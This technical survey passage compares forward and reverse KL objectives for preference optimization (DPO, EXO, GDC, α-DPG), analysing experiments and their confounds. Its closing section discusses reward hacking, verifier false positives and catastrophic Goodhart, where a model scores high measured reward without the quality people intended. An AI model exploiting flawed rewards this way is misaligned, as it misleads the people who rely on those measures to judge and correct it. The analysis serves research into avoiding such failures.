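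The theorem has another limitation at the values of β that developers normally use. Ordinary DPO corresponds to βᵣ = 1 and βπ = β, so the divergence uses a softened version of π, proportional to π^β a^(1−β). In the earlier example, the model gave two equally good answers probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, for a forward KL of 2.76. If the base model makes them equally likely and β is 0.1, the softened model gives them probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and the forward KL is only 0.06. DPO therefore applies little of the pressure people associate with forward KL to cover every mode. This may help explain why DPO models trained on evenly balanced data in the occupation experiments always gave the same gender.

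*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents forward KL as the wrong direction and EXO as the correction. The loss it prints for EXO on preference pairs also has the wrong sign, so minimizing it would favour the rejected response.

### EXO's experiments

Ji and colleagues tested their methods on summarizing Reddit posts and on dialogue, using the open model Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of the initial fine-tuned model and with the responses that labellers had chosen in the dataset. The table shows win rates in percent.

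| Method | Training signal | Summaries vs initial model | Summaries vs chosen | Dialogue vs initial model | Dialogue vs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO | Pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| DPO | Reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO | Reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |

EXO also did best at training a 6-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, beating its closest competitor by 10% according to GPT-4 and 5% according to human judges. In a separate test of writing positive film reviews with GPT-2, EXO earned more reward than DPO at the same KL divergence from the initial model. Generalized DPO improved on the pairwise version with four candidates but got worse with eight. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to averaging over modes, since more candidates bring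 the loss closer to a true forward KL.

These results do not isolate the direction of the divergence. With a single pair there is no middle response to average over, and the methods differ in another way. To keep the reverse KL finite, EXO replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε. If 70% of labellers prefer y to y′, DPO's loss is lowest when the model also predicts 70%. EXO's loss is lowest when the log-odds of the model's prediction are

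(0.7 − 0.3) × log((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.001, this is a prediction of 94%. Forward KL averages the labels, whereas reverse KL averages their log-odds, which the smoothing has made very large. EXO on pairs therefore has a sharper target than DPO at the same β, and that target is no longer the optimum of the penalized objective. The main comparisons used the same β settings for both methods, so some of EXO's advantage in win rate could come from stronger optimization. This objection applies less to the film-review test, which compares the methods at equal KL.

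Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, extend EXO to other f-divergences. They name the directions the opposite way, calling DPO reverse and EXO forward. Their main comparison copies the win rates of DPO and EXO from Ji and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication. They also compare six divergences themselves on the dialogue data, where the best one beats the divergence that corresponds to DPO by more than 20% in win rate. The best divergence comes from a family that runs from KL(π‖p) to KL(p‖π), at a setting close to KL(π‖p). Their loss for pairs uses the same smoothed labels as EXO, so it has the same confound. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) likewise notes that f-PO has a different notion of the optimal target when simplified to paired data.

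The size of EXO's lead also depends on a weak DPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO at least as good as PPO on summaries and dialogue, but it trailed PPO by 20 points on summaries in the EXO experiments. None of the win rates measure diversity, where a forward-KL method should have the advantage. Ji and colleagues argue that diversity is worthwhile only if the additional responses are good.

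### Alignment as distribution learning

In 2025, Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, proposed dropping the reward from the definition of the problem. They assume that an ideal language model π* exists and that labellers choose according to its probabilities:

probability of preferring y to y′ = π*(y)^γ / (π*(y)^γ + π*(y′)^γ)

The exponent γ, usually between 0 and 1, controls how strongly differences in probability affect the choice. This is the preference distribution of Dumoulin and colleagues with an exponent added, and the aim is to recover π* itself. A revised version of the paper, *Beyond RLHF* (2025), gives three training objectives:

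- **Preference maximum likelihood** minimizes −log σ(γ log(π(y₊)/π(y₋))). It resembles DPO without the base model in the margin.
- **Preference distillation** trains a reward model on the labels, then fits the language model to the probabilities that the reward model predicts for each pair. It minimizes a forward KL over labels, with graded probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels.
- **Reverse KL** maximizes the learned reward plus γ times the entropy of the model. Without the entropy term and with a KL penalty, it would be ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

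In practice, all three add a penalty β KL(π‖a).

The paper proves that the forward KL from π* to the trained model shrinks in proportion to 1/n for each objective, where n is the number of labelled pairs. For preference maximum likelihood, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is a constant times

(C/γ²) × log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here |Π| is the number of models in Π, the set under consideration. The proof assumes that Π is finite and includes π*. The coverage coefficient C compares errors on responses from π* with errors on the responses in the dataset. The theorem omits the penalty for moving away from the base model.

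All three methods thus achieve a low forward KL, including the one that minimizes reverse KL. This is possible because π* is among the available models and minimizes both directions. But the hidden constants in the guarantee grow exponentially with R, the largest amount by which a response's log-probability can differ from the average. One step of the proof multiplies the error by e^(4γR). For texts with R = 50 nats and γ = 0.1, that factor is about 500 million, so the guarantee is of little use for a realistic dataset.

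The bound for the reverse-KL objective can be smaller because its coverage term depends only on the reward models, which may form a simpler class than the language models. *Beyond RLHF* uses this to explain why reinforcement learning usually outperforms DPO. However, these are upper bounds, and a method with a larger upper bound need not have a larger error.

The paper also considers minimizing forward KL to the learned preference distribution directly, but rejects this as intractable because it requires a normalizing constant or samples from the target. DPG needs neither, since it uses unnormalized scores and samples from a proposal. The practical obstacle is the variance of the importance weights, which could be very high here because the target lacks the factor a(y) that keeps GDC's targets near the base model.

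The experiments compare each objective with its closest existing method. REBEL, the existing method closest to preference distillation, uses squared error to fit differences in log-probability to differences in reward. The table shows percentage win rates, judged by GPT-4 against human-written summaries for two Pythia models, and length-controlled on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, for Llama-3-8B.

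| Method | Summaries, 2.8B | Summaries, 6.9B | Chat, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 | 44.7 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 | 59.0 | 53.2 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 82.5 | 52.0 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 83.9 | 54.5 |
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 82.0 | not tested |
| Reverse KL with entropy | 73.0 | 84.0 | not tested |

On summaries, each new objective beat its counterpart by only 1 to 3 points, and with about 600 test examples the standard error of a single win rate is up to 2 points. The gap between the methods that learn from labels alone and those that use a reward model was much larger. Preference distillation, which minimizes a forward KL over labels, did about as well as the reverse-KL objective. This is evidence against the view that the direction of the divergence is DPO's main weakness.

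The chat results are less consistent. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, preference maximum likelihood scored 46.5%, DPO 45.1% and preference distillation 41.9%. The original abstract stated that the framework, especially preference distillation, consistently matched or outperformed reinforcement learning and DPO. The revised version describes its methods as competitive.

### When labellers prefer rare answers

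Distribution learning assumes that the preferred answer in a pair is the more probable one under the ideal model. Suppose the base model gives a common answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and labellers prefer the unusual answer 60% of the time. With γ = 1, the ideal model must give the unusual answer 60% of the time. With γ = 0.1, this rises to 98%, since the ratio of the probabilities is 1.5¹⁰. The tilted target instead multiplies the base model's ratio by 1.5 to the power 1/β, so it gives the unusual answer 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.1.

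If labellers chose the unusual answer because it was a welcome change, none of the higher figures matches what they want. Once a model gives that answer 98% of the time, it is no longer unusual, and the same labellers might prefer the other one. Both approaches treat the preference as fixed, but at comparable settings the tilted target changes the base model less.

Different wordings of the same answer cause a more basic problem. Suppose the base model answers a question with "Yes." half the time and with a longer explanation the other half, and the explanation has a million equally likely wordings. Labellers prefer "Yes." to any one wording by three to one. With γ = 1, the ideal model must make "Yes." three times as likely as each wording, so "Yes." gets only 0.0003% of the probability. The tilted target at β = 1 gives it 75%, because the base model already splits the explanation's half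 of the probability among its wordings.

*Beyond RLHF* argues that the assumption is no stronger than those behind existing methods, which it merely makes explicit. But those methods make a different assumption. If labellers did follow π*, the reward would be γ log π* plus a constant, and DPO's target would be proportional to a(y) π*(y)^(γ/β). This still depends on the base model, and in general it is not π*. The penalty β KL(π‖a) restores some of the base model's influence in practice. For the reverse-KL objective, the optimum becomes proportional to

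a(y)^(β/(β+γ)) × exp(r(y)/(β + γ))

With β = γ = 0.5, this gives the unusual answer 33% of the time.

### Responses that nobody compared

Under ideal conditions, the direction of the KL divergence does not affect the optimum. DPO, KL-penalized reinforcement learning and minimizing forward KL to the tilted target all have the same optimum if labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, every pair appears often enough, and the language model can represent the tilted target. EXO also has this optimum when it uses the correct rewards and enough candidates.

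Real datasets usually contain one label for each pair and cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses. One label is not enough to tell that the preferred response would win only 70% of the time. If a pair appears once and the model can adjust it freely, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. Dumoulin and colleagues mention identity preference optimization, which uses a squared loss to keep regularization effective when preferences look deterministic. The margin can also grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

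The lost probability can go to responses outside the dataset, which do not appear in the loss. Suppose the comparisons for the four-answer question cover only the correct answers, B, C and D, and labellers find them equally good. The loss is lowest whenever B, C and D keep their ratio of 6:3:1. A model that keeps this ratio but gives the wrong answer, A, 90% of the time therefore fits the labels as well as one that never does. The model that gives A has a forward KL of log 10, or 2.3, from the filtered target, but its KL over labels is zero.

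A's probability after training depends on the reference model and on how the network generalizes. If the model had one adjustable score per answer, a DPO step would change only the scores of the two compared answers, so all the others would keep their base-model proportions to one another. In this example nothing would change, and A would stay at 50%. In a real network the answers share parameters, so training on some answers changes the probabilities of others in ways the loss does not control.

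A penalty computed on the model's own samples can apply to responses that aren't in the dataset. Preference maximum likelihood uses such a penalty. In the summarization experiments with the smaller Pythia model, it ended at a KL(π‖a) of 31, compared with 64 for DPO, and had a similar win rate. But the penalty only keeps the probabilities of unseen responses close to the base model's. To determine which of those responses are good, the developer needs new labels or a reward model that generalizes to them.

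## Experiments against KL-penalized reinforcement learning

Four studies by overlapping groups of researchers compare forward KL with reinforcement learning on language models. In the first two, GDC kept more variety than KL-penalized reinforcement learning, but fewer of its texts met the constraint. The third fitted models to the same targets using several divergences, and forward KL often did worst. In the fourth, on theorem proving, coverage was widest with divergences close to forward KL. The studies differ in what they changed besides the divergence, which affects how far each result can be trusted.

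### Seventeen constraints on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on 17 pointwise constraints, one at a time. Nine required a particular word, ranging in frequency from "US" (in 0.7% of GPT-2's texts) to "amusing" (in 0.006%). Four required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The other four required a classifier to label the text as positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

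GDC fitted the filtered target for each constraint. Khalifa and colleagues compared it with three kinds of reinforcement learning:

- REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for texts that pass
- REINFORCE with the target's own score, P(y), as the reward
- PPO with a reward of 1 for texts that pass and a KL penalty, as in earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues

Plain REINFORCE soon met almost every constraint, but its texts degenerated into strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". Using P(y) as the reward concentrated probability on very few texts, as Parshakova and colleagues had predicted. For the "very positive" classifier, all 10,000 sampled texts were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" GDC, which used the same P(y), did not collapse.

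PPO with the penalty produced that sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 and one other text 3,560 times, so two texts made up 80% of its output. Khalifa and colleagues found diversity this low on only five of the 17 constraints. On average across all 17, PPO met the constraints slightly more often than GDC, but its texts were less varied and its training was much less stable. GDC ended closest to the filtered target in forward KL and stayed closest to GPT-2.

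GDC's average success rate was still below 100% and rising when training stopped. Part of its variety could therefore have come from texts that failed the constraint and resembled GPT-2's usual output. To check this, Khalifa and colleagues compared vocabulary only among texts that satisfied the constraint, using 4,000 for each constraint, and GDC still had the widest vocabulary.

The comparison favoured GDC in two ways. First, GDC used batches of 2,048 texts and the baselines used batches of 256 for the same number of updates, so GDC learned from eight times as many texts. Larger batches also make training smoother, which could explain some of the difference in stability. Second, the metric was forward KL to the filtered target, which GDC minimizes, while PPO with a penalty has a tilted target and minimizes a different divergence.

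### Was the penalty well tuned?

Korbak and colleagues removed the first advantage by giving every method batches of 512 texts. They set ten tasks but ran reinforcement learning only on the six with pointwise constraints, because the reward could not express the other four. The pattern was the same as before. All of REINFORCE's texts met the constraints, with a KL(π‖a) of 65 to 117 nats. PPO with the penalty met the constraints in 68% to 100% of texts, and GDC with a variance-reducing baseline in 49% to 77%. Korbak and colleagues again saw very unstable training with the penalty, so the smaller batches in the earlier study can't have been the only cause.

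Both studies set the penalty in a way that suited few of the tasks. They started β at 0.2 and let a controller adjust it to hold KL(π‖a) near 6 nats for every constraint. With a yes-or-no reward, the tilted target's divergence from the base model can't exceed that of the filtered target, which is −log Z. For positive sentiment, which 17% of GPT-2's texts already have, this limit is 1.8 nats. No value of β has an optimum at 6 nats, so the controller would keep weakening the penalty until the model reached 6 nats some other way, for example by no longer producing most kinds of positive text. If β had stayed at 0.2, the optimum would have had 97% positive texts at a divergence of only 1.6 nats.

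We can estimate how much of each model's movement was unnecessary. If a share m of the base model's texts pass and a share s of the trained model's texts pass, the smallest possible KL(π‖a) is

s log(s/m) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − m))

A model reaches this minimum by keeping the base model's proportions among the texts that pass and among those that fail. The table compares the minimum with the divergence that Korbak and colleagues measured. It uses Eikema's frequencies for the two single words and the measured shares for the other properties.

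| Required property | PPO with penalty: share | KL(π‖a) | Minimum | GDC with baseline: share | KL(π‖a) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 82% | 5.9 | 4.4 | 69% | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 68% | 6.0 | 5.4 | 77% | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| A science word | 100% | 5.9 | 2.8 | 54% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| A politics word | 100% | 5.9 | 2.7 | 49% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Positive sentiment | 98% | 6.0 | 1.6 | 60% | 1.9 | 0.5 |
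| Negative sentiment | 95% | 6.0 | 1.7 | 51% | 1.6 | 0.4 |

On the four common properties, PPO moved 3 to 4 nats farther than necessary, and GDC about 1 nat. On the two rare words, where 6 nats was a reasonable setting, PPO's excess was 1.4 and 0.6 nats, and GDC's was 1.2 on both. PPO's samples were also less diverse on the common properties, where its Self-BLEU, which measures shared phrases, was 4 to 5 points worse than GDC's. On "amazing" it was only 1 point worse, and on "WikiLeaks" it was 1 point better, although GDC included "WikiLeaks" more often.

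GDC's advantage in diversity therefore appeared mainly when the penalty was badly set. The experiments are good evidence that GDC needs less tuning, since its target follows from the constraint and has no β to choose, but they only weakly support the claim that forward KL preserves more diversity than a well-chosen penalty.

GDC also made changes that did not help it match the target. On positive sentiment, a divergence of 1.8 nats from the original model would have been enough to make every text positive, but GDC diverged by 1.9 nats and only 60% of its texts were positive. On politics words, GDC without the baseline had an estimated forward KL from the target of 2.70 after training, up from 2.65 before. It mentioned politics much more often, but the estimate suggests that the rest of its distribution worsened enough to roughly cancel that gain.

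### Four divergences with the same target

Go and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fitting each target separately with forward KL, reverse KL, total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence. They then measured the remaining distance to the target with all four, where finite. Their 13 tasks covered filtered targets, tilted targets and targets with required proportions.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + π)/2. In the version used here it is

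KL(p‖m) + KL(π‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon objective is symmetric and never exceeds 2 log 2 (about 1.39). Its pseudo-reward is log(1 + p/π) − log 2, which avoids the extremes of both KL directions. The table gives each objective's pseudo-reward for three outputs, omitting constants that do not affect the average update.

| Objective | Target probability is 1,000 times the model's | Target probability is half the model's | Target excludes the output |
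|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 6.9 | −0.7 | −∞ |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 6.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

The sentiment task tested KL-penalized reinforcement learning directly, since it is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to the tilted target. The reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text was positive, with β = 0.1. Reverse KL gave the highest sentiment scores and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three measures. The resulting model moved far from GPT-2 and produced texts with low entropy, and Go and colleagues judged that it had captured only part of the target. The other three objectives reduced all four measures, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

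The choice of reward may have made reverse KL look worse than it usually would. With a logarithmic reward and β = 0.1, the target multiplies each text's base probability by the tenth power of the classifier's probability that the text is positive. If that probability is 1%, the text loses 46 nats of log-probability. With a yes-or-no reward at the same β, the difference between passing and failing is only 10 nats. Go and colleagues attribute the collapse to the large negative pseudo-rewards that reverse KL gives to texts with very low target probability.

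In the second group of tasks, the model had to include "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "WikiLeaks" in its output. Forward KL did worse than every other objective on these tasks, even when the results were measured by forward KL. With the filtered target, reverse KL is infinite and could not be used, but total variation and Jensen–Shannon both did better than forward KL.

They suspect that the very uneven pseudo-rewards of forward KL make its gradients noisy. This cannot fully explain its disadvantage at the start of training on a filtered target, when every passing text has the same ratio p/π of 1/Z and every failing text has a ratio of zero. After subtracting the average, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon give updates in the same direction that differ only in size. Forward KL's disadvantage must therefore come from the size of its steps or from later in training, when the passing texts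 have different ratios. Larger batches reduced its noise but did not close the gap.

On the word tasks, reverse KL gave lower entropy than the other objectives, but Go and colleagues found no significant difference in the diversity of the sentences. Entropy per token can fall because a model's probabilities become more concentrated for ordinary word choices, while its texts still differ from one another.

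Another experiment used the language model T5 to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A summary passed if it named at least four people, places or other entities and all of them appeared in the article. Jensen–Shannon again came closer to the target than forward KL. The summaries also became more similar to human-written ones, although training never used those. Total variation did poorly at balancing how favourably texts describe religious groups. The base model was already near that target, and total variation gave noisy updates because it treats every difference, however small, as a full step up or down.

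With few exceptions, the same one or two objectives came closest to the target by every measure, although Go and colleagues had expected each objective to do best on its own measure. How reliably an objective can be optimized seems to have mattered more than which errors it penalizes in theory. When they plotted success against entropy, forward KL and reverse KL were at opposite ends, with forward KL producing more varied outputs and reverse KL more successful ones. Jensen–Shannon was among the best compromises in every experiment.

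The differences between objectives on the sentiment task persisted up to 1.5 billion parameters. Go and colleagues expect the same of still larger models, but that is a long extrapolation from one task, especially one where reverse KL faced such extreme penalties.

### Accuracy and coverage in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover that writes Lean proofs. They used 10,000 theorems known to be solvable and kept 200 for testing. Every training run had 200 updates, each using 512 proofs.

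They measured results by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled proofs is correct. If c of n sampled proofs of a theorem are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score is the average over all theorems. If one proof in 256 is correct, the theorem contributes 0.4% to pass@1, 6% to pass@16 and 100% to pass@256. Kruszewski and colleagues drew exactly 256 proofs per theorem, so their pass@256 is the share of theorems with at least one correct proof. Each test theorem is worth half a percentage point.

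The baselines included GRPO with no KL penalty and with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1. A third version of GRPO added a bonus for correct proofs to which the model assigned low probability. Another baseline, pass@k training, rewarded groups of proofs that contained at least one correct proof. Three more policy-gradient methods, RLOO, ReMax and GPG, used no KL penalty. The table lists all the runs in order of pass@1. The last column gives the entropy of the premises (the lemmas and earlier theorems that a proof relies on) in the sampled proofs.

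| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
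| α = 0.95 | 68.6 | 84.5 | 3.19 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| α = 0.98 | 69.8 | 83.5 | 2.88 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 2.85 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 2.45 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 2.74 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 2.59 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 2.69 |

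Models that prove more theorems on the first attempt generally prove fewer within 256 attempts. The parameter α controls this tradeoff. Training makes conservative changes to the model when α sets the objective close to forward KL, and produces high accuracy when α sets it close to the plain verifier reward.

The model trained with α = 0.25 had the best coverage. It proved 177 of the 200 theorems, one more than pure forward KL, two more than pass@k training, three more than GRPO with the penalty and four more than the base model. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 made a larger difference, reducing the number of proved theorems from 172 to 163, and at 0.98 the number rose again to 167. Such a small change in α should hardly matter, so much of the variation is probably chance, and the data do not show whether α = 0.25 is better than α = 0.

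GRPO with β = 0.1 provides the closest comparison with KL-penalized reinforcement learning. At that β, the tilted target is almost the same as the filtered target. Even for a theorem that the base model proves only 1% of the time, fewer than 1% of the tilted target's proofs are wrong. The penalized run therefore minimized reverse KL to nearly the same distribution for which the α = 0 run minimized forward KL. The forward KL run scored 1.1 points higher in pass@1 and proved two more theorems in pass@256, while the penalized model used slightly more varied premises.

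Both runs raised pass@1 by only 5 to 7 points and stayed far from the target, which would prove on the first attempt every theorem the base model can prove. They may have kept some of their coverage because 200 updates had not changed the model much.

At higher levels of accuracy, α-DPG did about as well as the best baseline or slightly better. GRPO with the bonus matched the coverage of α = 0.9 and was slightly more accurate. At α = 0.96, α-DPG matched the accuracy of ReMax and proved three more theorems. At α = 0.997, it was slightly more accurate than GPG and proved five more theorems. But α-DPG had more chances to score well, because Kruszewski and colleagues tried 13 values of α and only one strong KL penalty. An equally thorough search over β might have produced a similar range of tradeoffs. They also chose the best settings using the same 200 theorems on which they reported scores.

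### Which theorems became easier or harder

Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test theorems by how often each model proved them. A theorem was easy if at least 80% of the attempts were correct, medium from 20% to 80%, hard below 20%, and unsolved if all 256 attempts failed. The base model had 64 easy, 64 medium, 45 hard and 27 unsolved theorems. The table shows how many theorems changed category after training.

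| Change | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 | GRPO with bonus | GPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium to easy | 26 | 53 | 53 | 57 |
| Hard to medium or easy | 14 | 24 | 16 | 21 |
| Unsolved to solved | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Medium to hard | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium or hard to unsolved | 3 | 16 | 7 | 14 |

Training close to the plain verifier reward made most medium theorems easy and many hard theorems easier, but the model no longer solved about a third of the hard ones. Training at α = 0.25 improved results on fewer theorems, and very few became unsolved. A developer who can make only a few attempts at each theorem would prefer the first model, and one who can make hundreds would prefer the second.

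GRPO without a penalty followed the same pattern as GPG: 62 theorems moved from medium to easy, and 24 from medium or hard to unsolved. However, these counts start from a different classification of the base model and imply a pass@256 of 75.5%, not the reported 81.0%. GRPO with β = 0.1 lost only three theorems and gained four, again close to the result for α = 0.25.

Relative to the base model, GPG gained three theorems and lost 14. If each of those 17 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, so the loss of coverage under plain reward maximization is unlikely to come from chance in sampling the proofs. At α = 0.25, the model gained seven theorems and lost three, and a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. There is therefore good evidence that low α preserves coverage, but only weak evidence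 that it expands coverage beyond the base model's. The base model might also have solved some of the seven new theorems with another 256 attempts.

The premise entropies suggest that the loss of coverage came from using a narrower range of premises. An entropy of 4.14 corresponds to about 63 equally common premises, and GRPO's 2.60 corresponds to about 13. The figure is 48 with α = 0.25 and 51 with penalized GRPO. Kruszewski and colleagues report that premise variety generally rises with pass@256 and falls as pass@1 rises. But they counted premises in all 256 attempts, including failed ones. A model that fails more often can look more diverse because it tries many useless lemmas, so part of the fall in entropy after training could come from fewer failed attempts.

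The experiment covers one base model and one task. Kruszewski and colleagues list programming and larger model families as open questions. Lean also suits forward KL unusually well, because its checker rejects incorrect proofs.

### Comparisons that also change the target

Three 2026 methods described earlier resemble forward-KL training, but comparing them with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the divergence. Kaddour's Target Policy Optimization learned faster than GRPO, but its target changes with the model, so the result is little evidence about fitting a fixed target. With DRIFT, a difference in accuracy could come from the age of the samples as easily as from the divergence. Inverse probability scaling, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a target that does not depend on which outputs the base model makes more likely, so we would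 expect it to give more diversity than GRPO whichever divergence the training minimized.

*MaD-RL* did hold the target fixed while changing the direction of KL. Like the results of Go and colleagues, its mixed results suggest that the better direction depends on the target and the task.

The last table sets out what each of the four main studies held fixed.

| Study | Target | Divergence | Samples | Tuning |
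|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Filtered for GDC, tilted for PPO | Forward KL for GDC, reverse KL for PPO | 2,048 texts per update for GDC, 256 for the baselines | Penalty held PPO near 6 nats on every task |
| Korbak and colleagues | Filtered for GDC, tilted for PPO | Forward KL for GDC, reverse KL for PPO | 512 texts per update for all methods | Penalty held PPO near 6 nats on every task |
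| Go and colleagues | Same for all objectives within a task | Four, or three when reverse KL was infinite | Drawn from the model in training for all objectives | One β (0.1) on the sentiment task |
| Kruszewski and colleagues | Filtered for α-DPG, nearly the same for GRPO with β = 0.1 | From forward KL to almost the plain verifier reward | 512 proofs per update for all methods | 13 values of α, one strong KL penalty |

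## Flawed rewards and overoptimization

Some papers present distribution matching as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high measured reward without doing what people wanted. For example, *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that mode-seeking reverse KL may lead to reward hacking and proposes forward KL instead.

Forward KL measures how far a trained model is from its target (fitting error), but not how far the target is from what people want (target error). Suppose the base model writes two answers equally often, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one 0.2 points higher. At β = 0.1, the tilted target makes the worse answer 7.4 times as likely as the better one, and so does any model that matches the target. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, traces reward hacking to misrankings of this kind.

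### A classifier for a rare property

Suppose one base-model output in 10,000 has a required property. A classifier passes all of these outputs but also wrongly passes one in 1,000 of the others. Out of a million outputs, it passes the 100 correct ones and about 1,000 false positives. If the target distribution consists of the outputs that pass, about 91% of it is false positives, and a model with zero forward KL from that target produces them in the same proportion. Although the classifier labels about 99.9% of base-model outputs correctly, it would pass all of the trained model's outputs, including the false positives.

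Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a share m of outputs have the property, and the classifier passes a share τ of those and a share f of the rest, the genuine share of what passes is

τm / (τm + f(1 − m))

For 99% of the target to be genuine in this example, f would have to be about one in a million. Two classifiers with independent errors could achieve this rate if an output had to pass both, but real checkers often make the same mistakes. On the math problems in MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, with almost no effect on final accuracy. On the science questions in GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong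 answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

The error rate among accepted samples depends on the base model as well as the classifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied short programs, using a benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Resampling until a program passes the verifier gives an exact sample from the filtered target, so this experiment has no fitting error. Weaker models still had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, and many could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

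A stronger model's passing programs can be wrong less often even if the tests miss a larger share of its wrong programs, because it writes fewer of them. In Iyengar's measurements, the original tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, wrong programs would make up about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs and 12% of Vicuna-7B's.

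By the same arithmetic, targets for hard prompts are less reliable. If a test passes 1% of wrong answers, false positives make up about 1% of the target for a question that the base model answers correctly half the time, but about half of the target for a question that it answers correctly 1% of the time. Conditional DPG divides by Zₓ so that hard prompts count as much as easy ones, which also gives more influence to the targets with the most errors.

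*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general version of the problem. Developers can condition a predictive model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. A filtered target similarly conditions the base model on its output passing a test, which doesn't guarantee that the output has the quality the test was meant to measure.

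### Heavy-tailed reward errors

With numerical rewards, the damage depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL(π‖a) arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

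Their construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t and keeps the base model's relative probabilities within the groups above and below it. Suppose the base model exceeds any reward t ≥ 1 with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new model exceeds the threshold once in 100 answers, and its average reward rises by 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 answers, and its average reward still rises by 15, but at a divergence of only 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so if the extreme rewards are errors, true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

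For such rewards, the normalizing constant Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, is infinite at every β. The tilted target therefore does not exist, and neither direction of KL to it is defined. Sample estimates would not show this, because any finite sample gives a finite estimate of Z, determined mostly by the largest reward in the sample.

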